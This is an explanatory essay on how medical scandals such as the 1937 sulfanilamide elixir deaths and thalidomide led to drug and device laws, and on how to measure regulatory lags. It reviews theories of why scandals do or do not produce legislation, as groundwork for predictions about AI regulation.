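# How Medical Scandals Changed Regulation and What They Predict for AI

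## How medical products are regulated and how a lag is measured

Governments regulate medicines and medical devices more tightly than most other goods, and many of the laws they use followed disasters. In 1937 more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died from a liquid medicine whose maker had not checked that the solvent was safe. Within a year Congress passed an act requiring companies to prove to a federal agency that a new drug was safe before selling it. Do rules usually follow scandals like this, and if so, how quickly? Does the medical record help predict what governments will do about artificial intelligence (AI)? Here, a scandal means harm from a product, or fraud or concealment about it, that becomes widely known and that people blame on a maker or regulator.

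The usual view is that medical scandals lead to new regulation. Fraser, Redberg and Melvin (2025), in *The Origins of Regulations for Pharmaceutical Products and Medical Devices*, reviewed twentieth-century American and European rules and concluded that regulation was "almost always" a reaction to problems, crises or external pressures. Such histories often cite four cases: thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects; the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device; Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with faulty software; and the PIP breast implants, a fraud by their French manufacturer. External pressures include more than scandals, however. The article reports that pacemaker manufacturers did much to start the first European device law because they wanted one set of rules for all of Europe. It also pairs medical harms with the laws that followed them, but warns that these links may be "causal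 or coincidental".

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People compare it with medicines because companies in both fields do much of the testing of their own products, and because some harms may show up only after many people have started using a product.

### Drugs, devices and the FDA

The main American regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency with about 18,000 employees. It oversees drugs, medical devices, most food, cosmetics, tobacco and products that emit radiation, but it does not review all of them before they are sold. Congress decides which products need premarket approval, which means that a company must present evidence and get permission before selling the product. New drugs need this approval, with rare exceptions, but cosmetics and dietary supplements do not.

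Manufacturers develop the drugs that the FDA approves. As the agency explains to consumers, they also run the laboratory, animal and human tests, and its experts evaluate the results. The FDA generally does not test drugs itself. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use and that it can make the drug to federal quality standards. Approval means that the FDA judged the benefits to outweigh the risks for that use, though the drug may still cause harm.

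Roughly, a drug acts chemically in or on the body, and a device works in some other way, as a pacemaker or a bandage does. The classification also depends on the purpose for which a company sells the product. Antidandruff shampoo, for example, is a cosmetic because it cleans hair and also a drug because it treats dandruff (Czopek 2025, *A product says it's 'FDA approved,' 'FDA registered' or 'FDA certified.'*). Before 1976 the FDA had no power to review devices before sale, so it sometimes stretched these categories and treated a device as a drug. Fraser and colleagues list bone cement, pregnancy-test kits and contact lenses among the examples.

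### The soft contact lens as an example

The soft contact lens has passed through most of the American regulatory system. Bausch & Lomb, an eye-care company, acquired the rights to a Czechoslovak invention and won approval to sell the lens on 18 March 1971, after a five-year effort, according to Contact Lens Spectrum's *Marking a Milestone*. The FDA regulated the lens material as a drug. Gleason, a regulatory consultant, writes in the history *Contact Lenses* that the company at first had to print extra labeling information with its advertisements.

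In 1976 Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, which now include elastic bandages and tongue depressors, need only general controls. Class II includes dialysis equipment and many catheters. Class III is for the highest-risk devices, such as mechanical heart valves. Congress also put every device that the FDA had been regulating as a drug into Class III, including soft contact lenses.

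A Class III device generally needs premarket approval, which FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes as the most stringent type of device application. The company submits laboratory studies on matters such as toxicology, wear and shelf life, and clinical studies that include data on adverse reactions, device failures and patients' complaints. If the evidence satisfies the agency, the company receives what FDA's *PMA Approvals* calls "in effect, a private license" to market that device. A competitor with a similar device would have to submit its own evidence.

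Most Class II devices take a lighter route, known as 510(k) after a section of the act. The company compares its device with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the American market. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* sets out the test, called substantial equivalence. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, the company must supply data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The agency usually decides within 90 days and does not typically inspect the factory first. The company can start selling the device as soon as the agency "clears" it.

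Substantial equivalence is a relative standard. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and the chain can run back to a device on sale before 28 May 1976. Until that date, the agency could not review devices in advance. The comparison usually does not involve patients. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication critical of the system, reports that about 8% of Class II applications include any clinical data.

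Soft lenses now go through both routes. Since 1994, daily-wear lenses have been in Class II, while extended-wear lenses, which people also keep in overnight, have stayed in Class III. Bausch & Lomb's SofLens66 received premarket approval as an extended-wear lens in December 1996, according to a copy of the federal record in Innolitics' *SOFLENS66(TM) (P960022)*. The company used 510(k) for a one-day disposable lens and named SofLens66 as the predicate. In its summary, copied in Innolitics' *SOFLENS(TM) ONE DAY DISPOSABLE (HILAFILCON A) VISIBILITY TINTED CONTACT LENS*, the company attributed the measured differences between the two lenses to slightly different water content. The FDA cleared the disposable lens in March 1998, after 79 days.

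No review before sale catches everything, so regulators also rely on post-market surveillance, the collection of reports of harm once a product is in use. Gleason recalls, for example, that preservatives in some packaged saline solutions for contact lenses irritated wearers' eyes, and that practitioners discovered this only after the products were approved. Around 2000, when manufacturers wanted to sell lenses for more than seven days of continuous wear, the FDA approved them on condition that the companies keep studying a large population of wearers.

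The European Union (EU) has a central agency for many medicines but none that approves devices. A device manufacturer goes instead to a notified body, a usually private organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products before sale. At the end of 2024 there were 50 notified bodies for medical devices. The EU ranks devices in four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. A coloured lens with no corrective power, meant for short-term use, falls in Class IIa, according to RegDesk, a consultancy that reports on the official guidance. Its maker therefore needs a notified body, and may choose any in the EU. According to EUPATI's training text *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment*, the notified body usually audits the company's quality management and, depending on the device, reviews the technical file and the clinical evaluation. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the maker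 puts a CE mark on the lens and can sell it across the EU.

Team-NB's *FAQ* (2025), from the notified bodies' trade association, gives 9 to 24 months as the typical time for an assessment. This is longer than the American 90 days, but the two figures cover different work, since a 510(k) decision usually comes without an inspection. A more serious worry is that the manufacturer is the notified body's client. Fraser and colleagues point out that a body may hesitate to withdraw a certificate on safety grounds when the client can take its files to another body.

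### Statute, regulation, guidance and standard

People say "the rules changed" about four different things. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. A regulation, in American usage, is a binding rule that an agency writes under authority from a statute. To make one, the FDA normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule that enters the Code of Federal Regulations. A White House office must review significant rules first. The regulation on soft lenses, *Soft (hydrophilic) contact lens* in the online edition of the code (eCFR), places daily-wear lenses in Class II and extended-wear lenses in Class III, and records an amendment of 4 March 1994.

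Guidance explains how an agency reads the law. It does not bind companies or the agency, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute and the regulations. A technical standard is more detailed. A standards organisation writes down how to measure or build something, and regulators may then recognise the method. Guidance can refer to these standards. For example, FDA's guidance document *Soft (Hydrophilic) Daily Wear Contact Lenses* (2023) recommends a water content of 38%, plus or minus 2 percentage points, for a lens made of polymacon, the material of the original Soflens. For the method of measurement, it refers to an international standard, ISO 18369, or an American one, ANSI Z80.20. A company that meets all the criteria in the guidance does not have to test its lens directly against a predicate.

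An EU "regulation" is a law that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopt together, so the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 corresponds to an American statute, not to an American agency's regulation. Guidance on the law can change without a legislative vote. For example, the EU's device coordination group revised its advice on how to classify devices on 20 April 2026, as the consultancy QbD Group (2026) reported.

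A scandal or smaller alarm may change one kind of rule and leave the others alone. In the 1980s, some people who slept in soft contact lenses developed corneal ulcers, which are open sores on the front of the eye. In 1989 manufacturers, in cooperation with the FDA, cut the wearing time on their labels from 30 days to seven, and in April of that year the agency issued new guidance on approval for extended wear. Congress passed no law in response, and the lenses stayed in the same regulatory class. A search limited to statutes would therefore find no response, although the change was large for wearers.

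Congress did amend the device law soon afterwards, in 1990, but the change loosened the rules. According to a notice from the GPO, the federal printing office, legislators thought the FDA was over-regulating many of the devices it had once treated as drugs. Daily-wear lenses moved to Class II in 1994 as a result of the amendment.

### Three lags

Even when everyone agrees which rule followed which scandal, the measured delay between them depends on where the count starts and stops. The delay can be split into three parts. The detection lag is the time from the first harm to disclosure, when the harm and its suspected cause became public. The enactment lag is the time from disclosure to the signing or adoption of a law. The application lag is the time from enactment to when the law's main duties become binding.

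| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2002 | The implant injures its first patient |
| 1 February 2004 | A legislator introduces a bill on implant safety |
| 1 June 2005 | A newspaper links a series of injuries to the implant |
| 1 July 2005 | The regulator issues new guidance to manufacturers |
| 1 December 2006 | The president signs the bill |
| 1 December 2009 | The law's main duties bind manufacturers |

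The detection lag is three years, the enactment lag is 18 months and the application lag is another three years. The enactment lag measures how fast politicians responded once they and the public knew. Patients waited seven and a half years from the first injury to binding duties, which is the figure that matters to them. The regulator's own first response took one month. The bill spent two years and ten months in the legislature, nearly half of that before the newspaper story. It was a pending bill, meaning one already before the legislature when the scandal broke. The enactment lag would probably have been longer if drafting had started only in June 2005.

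The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which followed the deaths of 1937, had a similar history. According to FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, the bill had languished in Congress for five years before it passed. A writer can therefore accurately report a lag of less than a year, counting from the deaths, or of five years, counting from the bill's introduction.

Choosing the dates requires judgement. Investigators usually identify the first harm in hindsight, and later research may find an earlier one. The disclosure date could be that of a letter in a medical journal or a front-page story months later. The enactment lag can be measured only where a law followed, so an average of these lags excludes scandals that led only to new guidance or to no change at all.

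The date a law starts to apply is often the hardest to fix, because legislators phase duties in and sometimes postpone them. The EU began to revise its device laws in 2008 and adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017. The regulation went into effect on 26 May 2021 (Eglovitch, 2021, *New MDCG guidance shows how devices fit into MDR's classification rules*), but the EU has put off full implementation until 2027. The application lag, counted from adoption, is therefore four years if it ends in 2021 and ten if it ends in 2027. Fraser and colleagues count about 20 years for the reform as a whole. The enactment lag for the PIP implants has to be measured separately, from a date after 2008, because that scandal broke when the revision was already under way.

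## Why a scandal might or might not lead to a law

Legislators were already working on the American drug act of 1938 and the European device law of 2017 when the scandals now linked to those laws broke. The scandals may have caused the laws, sped them up or changed their contents. Researchers have studied the link between disasters and laws mostly outside medicine, in areas such as oil spills, toxic waste and corporate fraud.

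### Public outcry and industry interests

In the tragedy account of regulation, a dramatic event shows the public what can go wrong in an unregulated market, people demand action, and elected officials pass a law. The event can be a sudden disaster, a slow epidemic or a piece of journalism. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007), a history of the 1938 act, calls this account a "commonplace assertion" among scholars. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's page *The Pure Food and Drug Act* applies it to the first federal food and drug law, saying that Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed unsanitary meat production in 1906 and that public outrage prompted Congress to act.

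The main rival explanation is capture theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971. He argued that industries obtain the rules that suit them. Under this theory, a law can pass without a scandal, because a company gains from rules that raise its competitors' costs or keep new ones out, and it can offer politicians votes and campaign money in return. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes how dairy farmers sought protection from margarine, which was much cheaper than butter. In 1886 Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged its manufacturers $600 a year, its wholesalers $480 and its retailers $48.

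Capture theory does not explain why some of these laws were so popular, and the tragedy account does not explain why many harms lead to no law. The law professor John Coffee combines the two accounts in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argues that investors are scattered and poorly organised, so the financial industry usually gets its way. A crisis briefly changes this by giving ambitious politicians a reason to organise investors. The same is probably true of patients, few of whom expect a medicine to injure them.

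### Two Senate votes on the 1906 act

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 offers a rare chance to measure these influences. Congress had considered several such bills since 1890 and passed none, because the affected industries wanted different things. Cottonseed-oil producers stopped one bill in the House because it threatened the sale of lard mixed with their oil. Distillers of "straight" whiskey wanted labels that would expose cheaper blended whiskey, and the blenders opposed them. Then, in the autumn of 1905, *Collier's* magazine ran a series on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, the heavily advertised remedies of the time.

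Law and Libecap compared Senate votes from before and after the articles. On 3 March 1903 senators voted on whether to consider a very similar bill, and on 21 February 1906 they voted on the bill that became the act. For each senator's state, Law and Libecap measured the size of the patent-medicine industry, the number of physicians and the presence of whiskey and food manufacturers. They used dues paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which wanted patent medicines regulated because of their alcohol content, as a proxy for consumer reformers. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each factor changed the probability of a yes vote, allowing for the senator's party and ideology.

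| Factor | Effect on a yes vote, 1903 | Effect on a yes vote, 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger patent-medicine industry | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Blended whiskey producers | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Straight whiskey producers | More likely | More likely |
| More physicians | No clear effect | More likely (weak evidence) |
| Higher temperance union dues | No clear effect | More likely |
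| Republican senator | No clear effect | More likely (weak evidence) |

The share of yes votes rose from 32% to 71%. Industry mattered in both years, with a senator from a straight-whiskey state about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes. By 1906 reformers mattered too, and a senator whose state had temperance dues one standard deviation higher was about 15 points more likely to vote yes.

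Law and Libecap conclude that industry, consumers, officials and the press all contributed, and that the press broke the deadlock. They also give officials a large role. Harvey Wiley, who ran the Bureau of Chemistry, the agency that would enforce the law, supplied campaigners with analyses of patent medicines. He also worked with the author of the *Collier's* series and ran well-publicised experiments in which government employees ate preservatives. The statistical model includes no measure of Wiley's efforts or of press coverage, so the evidence for their influence comes from the historical narrative and the change between the two votes.

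That change could have other causes. President Theodore Roosevelt was pressing his party to support the bill, and the 1903 vote was only procedural. A rough calculation from the published estimates also suggests that the fall in the patent-medicine effect and the rise in the temperance effect could be due to chance. *The Jungle* had already run as a serial, but it came out as a book only in the month of the second vote. The *Collier's* articles are more likely to have influenced the senators, and Law and Libecap connect the novel more directly with the Meat Inspection Act of the same year.

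The law did not give its supporters what they expected. Straight-whiskey makers lost their advantage after Wiley resigned, and the bureau had trouble winning in court. A 1912 amendment required it to prove fraud to get a company convicted for false claims about a cure. According to Law and Libecap, the bureau never succeeded in regulating patent medicines, the products that had caused the outcry.

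### Problems, solutions and politics

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained how a deadlock like this can end. He described three "streams" that run more or less independently:

- **Problems.** Officials can attend to only a few of the conditions that might need action. Statistics, complaints or a disaster may persuade them that one of these is a problem.
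- **Solutions.** Civil servants, academics and lobbyists work on proposals for years, often before anyone in power wants them.
- **Politics.** Elections, interest groups and the national mood determine what legislators are willing to support.

A "policy window" opens when a problem is pressing, a proposal is ready and the politics are favourable. Someone who has long promoted the proposal, a "policy entrepreneur", can then present it as the answer to the problem. The window may close within months, as attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have done enough. A scandal can therefore fail to produce a law if nobody has a workable proposal or if opponents delay action until the window closes.

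A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) uses congressional hearings to trace what legislators discussed after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The results varied by type of disaster. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for 14 years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The president signed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, in August 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were harder to see, and politicians were already sharply divided over nuclear power.

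Birkland (1998) later found, in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, that most such events changed the dominant issues in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some of which tried to widen the issue while others tried to contain it. However, a change of agenda is a much weaker result than a law, and an AI "warning shot" would have to produce both to bring the regulation that some people expect.

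Medical harm is less clearly a focusing event than an oil spill is, because a drug may injure people one at a time, in different towns and over several years, before any doctor sees the connection. According to a course note from MIT OpenCourseWare, Kingdon found transport policy more sensitive to crises than health policy, partly because a transport crisis has more concentrated effects. A medical scandal may therefore depend on a journalist or researcher who reports the scattered injuries together. If so, the disclosure is the focusing event, and politicians may react more to its timing and drama than to the number of people harmed.

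Public attention also fades. The economist Anthony Downs described the typical course in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*. At first only experts and interest groups care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved quickly. People gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the present arrangement. They become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. But the agencies and programmes created during the enthusiasm often survive, so the problem still gets more attention than it did at the start.

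Coffee describes a similar cycle in financial law. After a crisis passes, the industry regains its influence, regulators carry out the new law half-heartedly, and legislators eventually weaken it. He points out that by 2012 officials had relaxed the executive-pay rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis.

### The case against laws written in a crisis

Some scholars accept that scandals produce laws but think the laws are often bad. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the "availability heuristic", the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so that one vivid case makes it seem likely. People with little information of their own adopt what others appear to believe, and people with doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger more familiar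 and so more plausible.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York, where a company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. A neighbourhood grew up around the site, and the canal overflowed in 1976. Residents organised and the press covered the story. In August 1978 the state agreed to move 239 families, and in 1980 the federal government ordered 700 more to be moved. Congress then passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Yet follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Kuran and Sunstein considered it unproven that the contamination had ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

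In "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation", Kuran and Sunstein concede that public alarm can do good by drawing attention to neglected dangers. They propose peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public database of risks to help officials resist scares that the evidence does not support. But they chose their cases as examples of error, so the article cannot show how often a vivid event leads to overreaction. Love Canal also fits Kingdon's account, since the Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting an ambitious waste law before the publicity of 1978.

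Critics objected to treating public fear as a mistake. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of a later book by Sunstein, that people's fears reflect their cultural values. Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that these cultural differences themselves come from the limits of human reasoning, partly through social influence. Kahan and Slovic answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that cultural values also shape experts' views of risk, and that a democracy should not simply dismiss the public's views as faulty reasoning. They and Sunstein mainly disagreed about whether governments should follow public alarm. But if Kahan and Slovic are right, the same scandal may alarm some groups and not others, which would make a law harder to pass.

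Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Among other things, the act restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the legal scholar Roberta Romano shows that Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s. She criticizes reformers for attaching this and other old proposals to the scandal, although published research suggested that they would do little for investors. Congress also passed a stalled campaign-finance bill after Enron collapsed, even though nobody had alleged that the company's political donations caused its failure.

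Romano later argued in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that regulation works as a one-way ratchet, in which each crisis adds rules. She argued that legislators draw these rules from existing proposals because they feel they must act quickly. She recommends more experiments and sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it.

Coffee replies that without a crisis there would be little reform, and that legislators usually remove the flaws in the resulting laws soon afterwards. Brown (2006) judged in *Criticizing the Critics* that Sarbanes-Oxley seemed to have improved how companies were run, though he acknowledged that there were no data yet on whether its benefits exceeded its costs. Others complain that crises change too little. According to *A Wasted Crisis*, a New Republic review of books on Dodd-Frank, three political scientists called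 the 2008 crash a wasted crisis.

### Predictions for the medical cases

If Kingdon is right, a scandal should lead to a law sooner when a bill is already pending, because legislators have done much of the drafting and bargaining. The oil-spill law fits this prediction, but Sarbanes-Oxley is a reason not to rely on it too much. Congress wrote that bill after Enron failed, and the president signed it about eight months after the first hearing. Old ideas may be enough to produce a law quickly if opponents are weak, and a bill that has been pending for years may have powerful opponents. If a scandal failed to get a long-pending bill passed, that would count against the prediction.

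The theories also differ in what they predict a law will contain. If the tragedy account is right, the law's main duties should address the failure that caused the outcry. Kingdon and Romano would expect those duties to appear in proposals older than the scandal, and Stigler would expect the law to benefit established companies. One provision can fit all three descriptions, so for each medical case it helps to ask whether the new rule would have prevented the harm and whether anyone had proposed it before the disclosure.

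Downs and Coffee both give reasons to expect support for a law to fade with delay. If so, a bill that does not pass within a year or two of the disclosure should tend to fail or emerge weaker, unless a new scandal revives it. The Senate, for example, acted on Sarbanes-Oxley only after the WorldCom scandal followed Enron's. But public concern can last. Kuran and Sunstein report that Americans still ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems in 1987, nine years after Love Canal became national news. Support may also fade after a law passes, when companies can press for later deadlines and softer guidance. This would lengthen the application lag but not the enactment lag.

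## Sulfanilamide, thalidomide and the testing of drugs

The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 were both pending bills that passed after disasters, so they help show how a scandal affects legislation. Thalidomide, the drug that led to the 1962 law, also injured children in many other countries, whose governments took from months to 15 years to pass a law in response.

### The elixir of 1937

Sulfanilamide was an early and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and by 1937 several American companies sold it as tablets or powder. In June of that year, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is chemically related to antifreeze and causes kidney failure. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports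 that the company's laboratory checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The company sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September.

On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association (AMA) that patients were dying. The AMA's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and newspapers and radio stations carried the association's warning. Detection took only about five weeks. The elixir killed people within one to three weeks, and several of the victims lived in the same town. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the death toll at 71 adults and 34 children.

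The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recovering the elixir. They checked sales slips one at a time, and some prescriptions listed only a first name and an age. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six caused all the deaths. Selling an untested, poisonous medicine was legal under the 1906 act. The agency could seize this one only because the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

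### What the deaths added to the 1938 act

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, by Carpenter and Sin, uses the 1938 act to examine the account that tragedies lead to regulation. The FDA's official history, *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, fully supports that account, crediting the public outcry with both reshaping the bill's drug provisions and pushing the bill through Congress. There is much better evidence that the outcry reshaped the drug provisions than that it got the bill passed.

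David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the original bill in 1933, gives dates and votes for each stage in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, though he admits to being "a biased judge". He writes that there was seldom any reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The Senate passed one version in May 1935 and the House passed another in June 1936, but the two chambers failed to agree on who should police advertising. The House wanted to leave it to the Federal Trade Commission, which many medicine makers preferred to the FDA, and voted 190 to 70 against a compromise. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, six months before Massengill shipped its first bottle. The Senate had therefore voted for a bill twice before the poisonings, although Paul Wax, who has studied them, told The Scientist that it took a disaster "to get the senators to vote".

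After the deaths, the House took no action on the bill in a special session that autumn. In March 1938 Congress passed a separate law that left advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, which settled the dispute that had stopped the bill in 1936. Apple growers then caused a new delay because they feared strict limits on insecticide residues and wanted more power to challenge such limits in court. A House committee gave them so much of what they wanted that the Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the old law. The House passed the bill with that provision on 1 June 1938, more than seven months after the poisonings became public, and negotiators from the two chambers then weakened the provision. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June.

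The bill might well have passed in 1938 without the deaths. Ballentine's judgement that they "hastened final enactment" is plausible, but the timing does not prove it, because the advertising dispute also ended in the same months.

Cavers calls the deaths "directly responsible for adding" to the bill the section on new drugs, which required proof of safety. The earlier bills had no such section, and Cavers thought the disaster could have happened even if Congress had passed one of them, although the government would then have had a better legal ground for seizing the elixir. He and the other drafters had kept to the FDA's existing job of catching violations after they occurred. He thought a licensing system would have protected consumers better but was not politically practicable. After the poisonings, the Senate passed a separate bill on new drugs without debate, and the House put a similar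 one into the main bill.

The new section therefore fits the tragedy account well. It entered the bill only after the deaths, and it addressed the failure that caused them, since a few simple animal tests would have shown that the solvent was toxic. The rest of the act, on matters such as cosmetics and food standards, came from proposals that had been pending for years, as Kingdon would expect.

However, the public played a smaller part than the phrase "public outcry" suggests. Cavers found that the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He blamed the sparse coverage on newspapers' fear of losing advertising. Five months after the president signed the act, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

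Officials did much to connect the deaths to the need for regulation. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a later book by Carpenter, describes how. Early press reports had played down the poisonings as a problem of Black patients in the South. The Secretary of Agriculture then distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking the elixir for a sore throat. FDA officials took reporters with them as they seized bottles, and argued that new drugs needed a government licence. Harvey Wiley had worked with journalists in a similar way before the 1906 act.

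Most of the 1938 act took effect after a year, but the section on new drugs applied at once. Its weakness, which became important later, was that a company could sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company's application took effect automatically.

### Thalidomide in Europe and at the FDA

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s. Patients seemed unable to take a fatal overdose, a great advantage over the barbiturates then in use. West Germans could buy it without a prescription. By the end of the decade it was on sale in 46 countries and sold almost as well as aspirin, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Doctors also recommended it to pregnant women for morning sickness.

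The first warnings about thalidomide came in 1960, when German medical journals reported that some long-term users were developing peripheral neuritis, a painful nerve condition of the hands and feet. Meanwhile, doctors in several countries were seeing babies with phocomelia, a very rare defect in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing, so that a hand may grow directly from the shoulder. Nobody knew the cause. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, sent questionnaires to the parents, and about 20% of the mothers reported having taken thalidomide. When he asked about the drug by name, half of the mothers said they had taken it, presumably because some had not thought a sleeping pill worth mentioning before.

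Lenz told Grünenthal of his suspicion on 15 November 1961 and announced it at a medical meeting on 20 November. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently reached the same conclusion. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany that month. By then it had caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Fraser and colleagues also give an estimate of 2,000 deaths.

Thalidomide's harm took about four years to detect, compared with five weeks for the elixir. The drug harmed the babies of women who took it while pregnant, and the harm became visible only months later. No single doctor saw many cases. Regulators in Canada and elsewhere had approved thalidomide, so requiring approval was not enough to keep it off the market.

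In the United States, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month or so earlier. According to the agency's historian John Swann, in the interview FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, she thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research, and she returned the application as incomplete within the 60 days. Early in 1961 she learned about the nerve damage from a British medical journal. She had worked during the Second World War on how drugs pass from a mother to a fetus, and she then asked Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy.

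Merrell complained to Kelsey's superior and threatened to go to the head of the agency, but her colleagues supported her. The application was still open when Lenz made his announcement. Merrell withdrew it in March 1962.

Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but patients still received it because the 1938 law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for research, with few conditions. Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them to as many as 20,000 patients. The FDA had assumed that the study involved a few dozen doctors, as was usual. Doctors did not have to record who received the tablets, and counts of the pregnant women among the patients range from 207 to more than 600. Swann puts the number of affected American children at about 17. The parents of about seven had obtained the drug abroad, and the other ten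 or so cases came from the tablets Merrell had distributed, nominally for research.

### Kefauver's bill

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, chairman of the Senate's antitrust and monopoly subcommittee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. Witnesses described enormous markups. A former company executive then drew wide attention by saying that some of the products did not work. In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that would have shortened drug patents, restricted marketing and given the FDA more control over trials. It would also have required proof of efficacy, meaning evidence that a drug does what its maker claims. The industry, the AMA and many medical researchers opposed the bill, and the White House did not support it.

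The German announcement of November 1961 did not help the bill. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who had seen affected babies in Europe, described them to the FDA and later to Congress. A few newspaper reports followed, and then the story faded. Kefauver and his staff gave the *Washington Post* an account of Kelsey's refusal, and in July the paper put it on the front page. This time the story spread across the country and abroad. In August President John F. Kennedy warned Americans that they might still have thalidomide in their medicine cabinets, and gave Kelsey a medal. In October he signed the bill, now called the Kefauver-Harris amendments.

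The enactment lag was therefore 11 months from the disclosure in Germany but only three from the story in the *Post*. Officials and some legislators had known the essential facts for months before July, but the bill made no progress until Kefauver arranged the publicity. He is a good example of what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur.

Kefauver introduced his bill before anyone had linked thalidomide to birth defects. This contradicts Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, an FDA article for the law's anniversary, which suggests that the law might never have been proposed without Kelsey's persistence. But the scandal probably did decide whether the bill passed. Kefauver later said that the bill had been losing momentum before he alerted the press. *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) reports that Kennedy went from opposing the bill to calling it too weak within a few weeks. There is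 much stronger evidence here than in 1938 that a scandal rescued a bill, but weaker evidence that it supplied new ideas, because Kefauver's 1961 bill already contained the efficacy requirement and the controls on trials.

Congress dropped the provisions on patents and prices that Kefauver had sought, and it set aside Kennedy's proposal for a law on medical devices. Some critics argued that the new law instead raised prices. *The Real Thalidomide Baby* (Glauberman, 1997) summarises their case that the new testing requirements roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug and so kept smaller competitors out. That result would fit Stigler's argument that regulation usually serves the industry it regulates, although the established companies had fought the bill.

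### Would the 1962 rules have stopped thalidomide?

The 1962 law is best known for requiring proof of efficacy from controlled trials, which compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not. Thalidomide was an effective sedative but unsafe, and the 1938 law already required companies to show that a drug was safe. Other parts of the 1962 law are more closely related to what happened with thalidomide.

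| Main provisions of the 1962 law | Connection with thalidomide |
|---|---|
| Companies must prove that a drug works | Little, because the drug did work as a sedative |
| The FDA must approve a drug before sale | Ended the 60-day limit that Kelsey had to work around |
| Companies must give the FDA a plan for each trial and keep records | Would have revealed how many doctors had the tablets |
| Patients must consent to taking part in a trial | Would have told them that the drug was experimental |
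| Companies must report harm from drugs on sale | Might have shortened the detection lag in countries where the drug was on sale |
| The FDA, not the Federal Trade Commission, controls prescription drug advertising | None in the United States, where the drug was never on sale |

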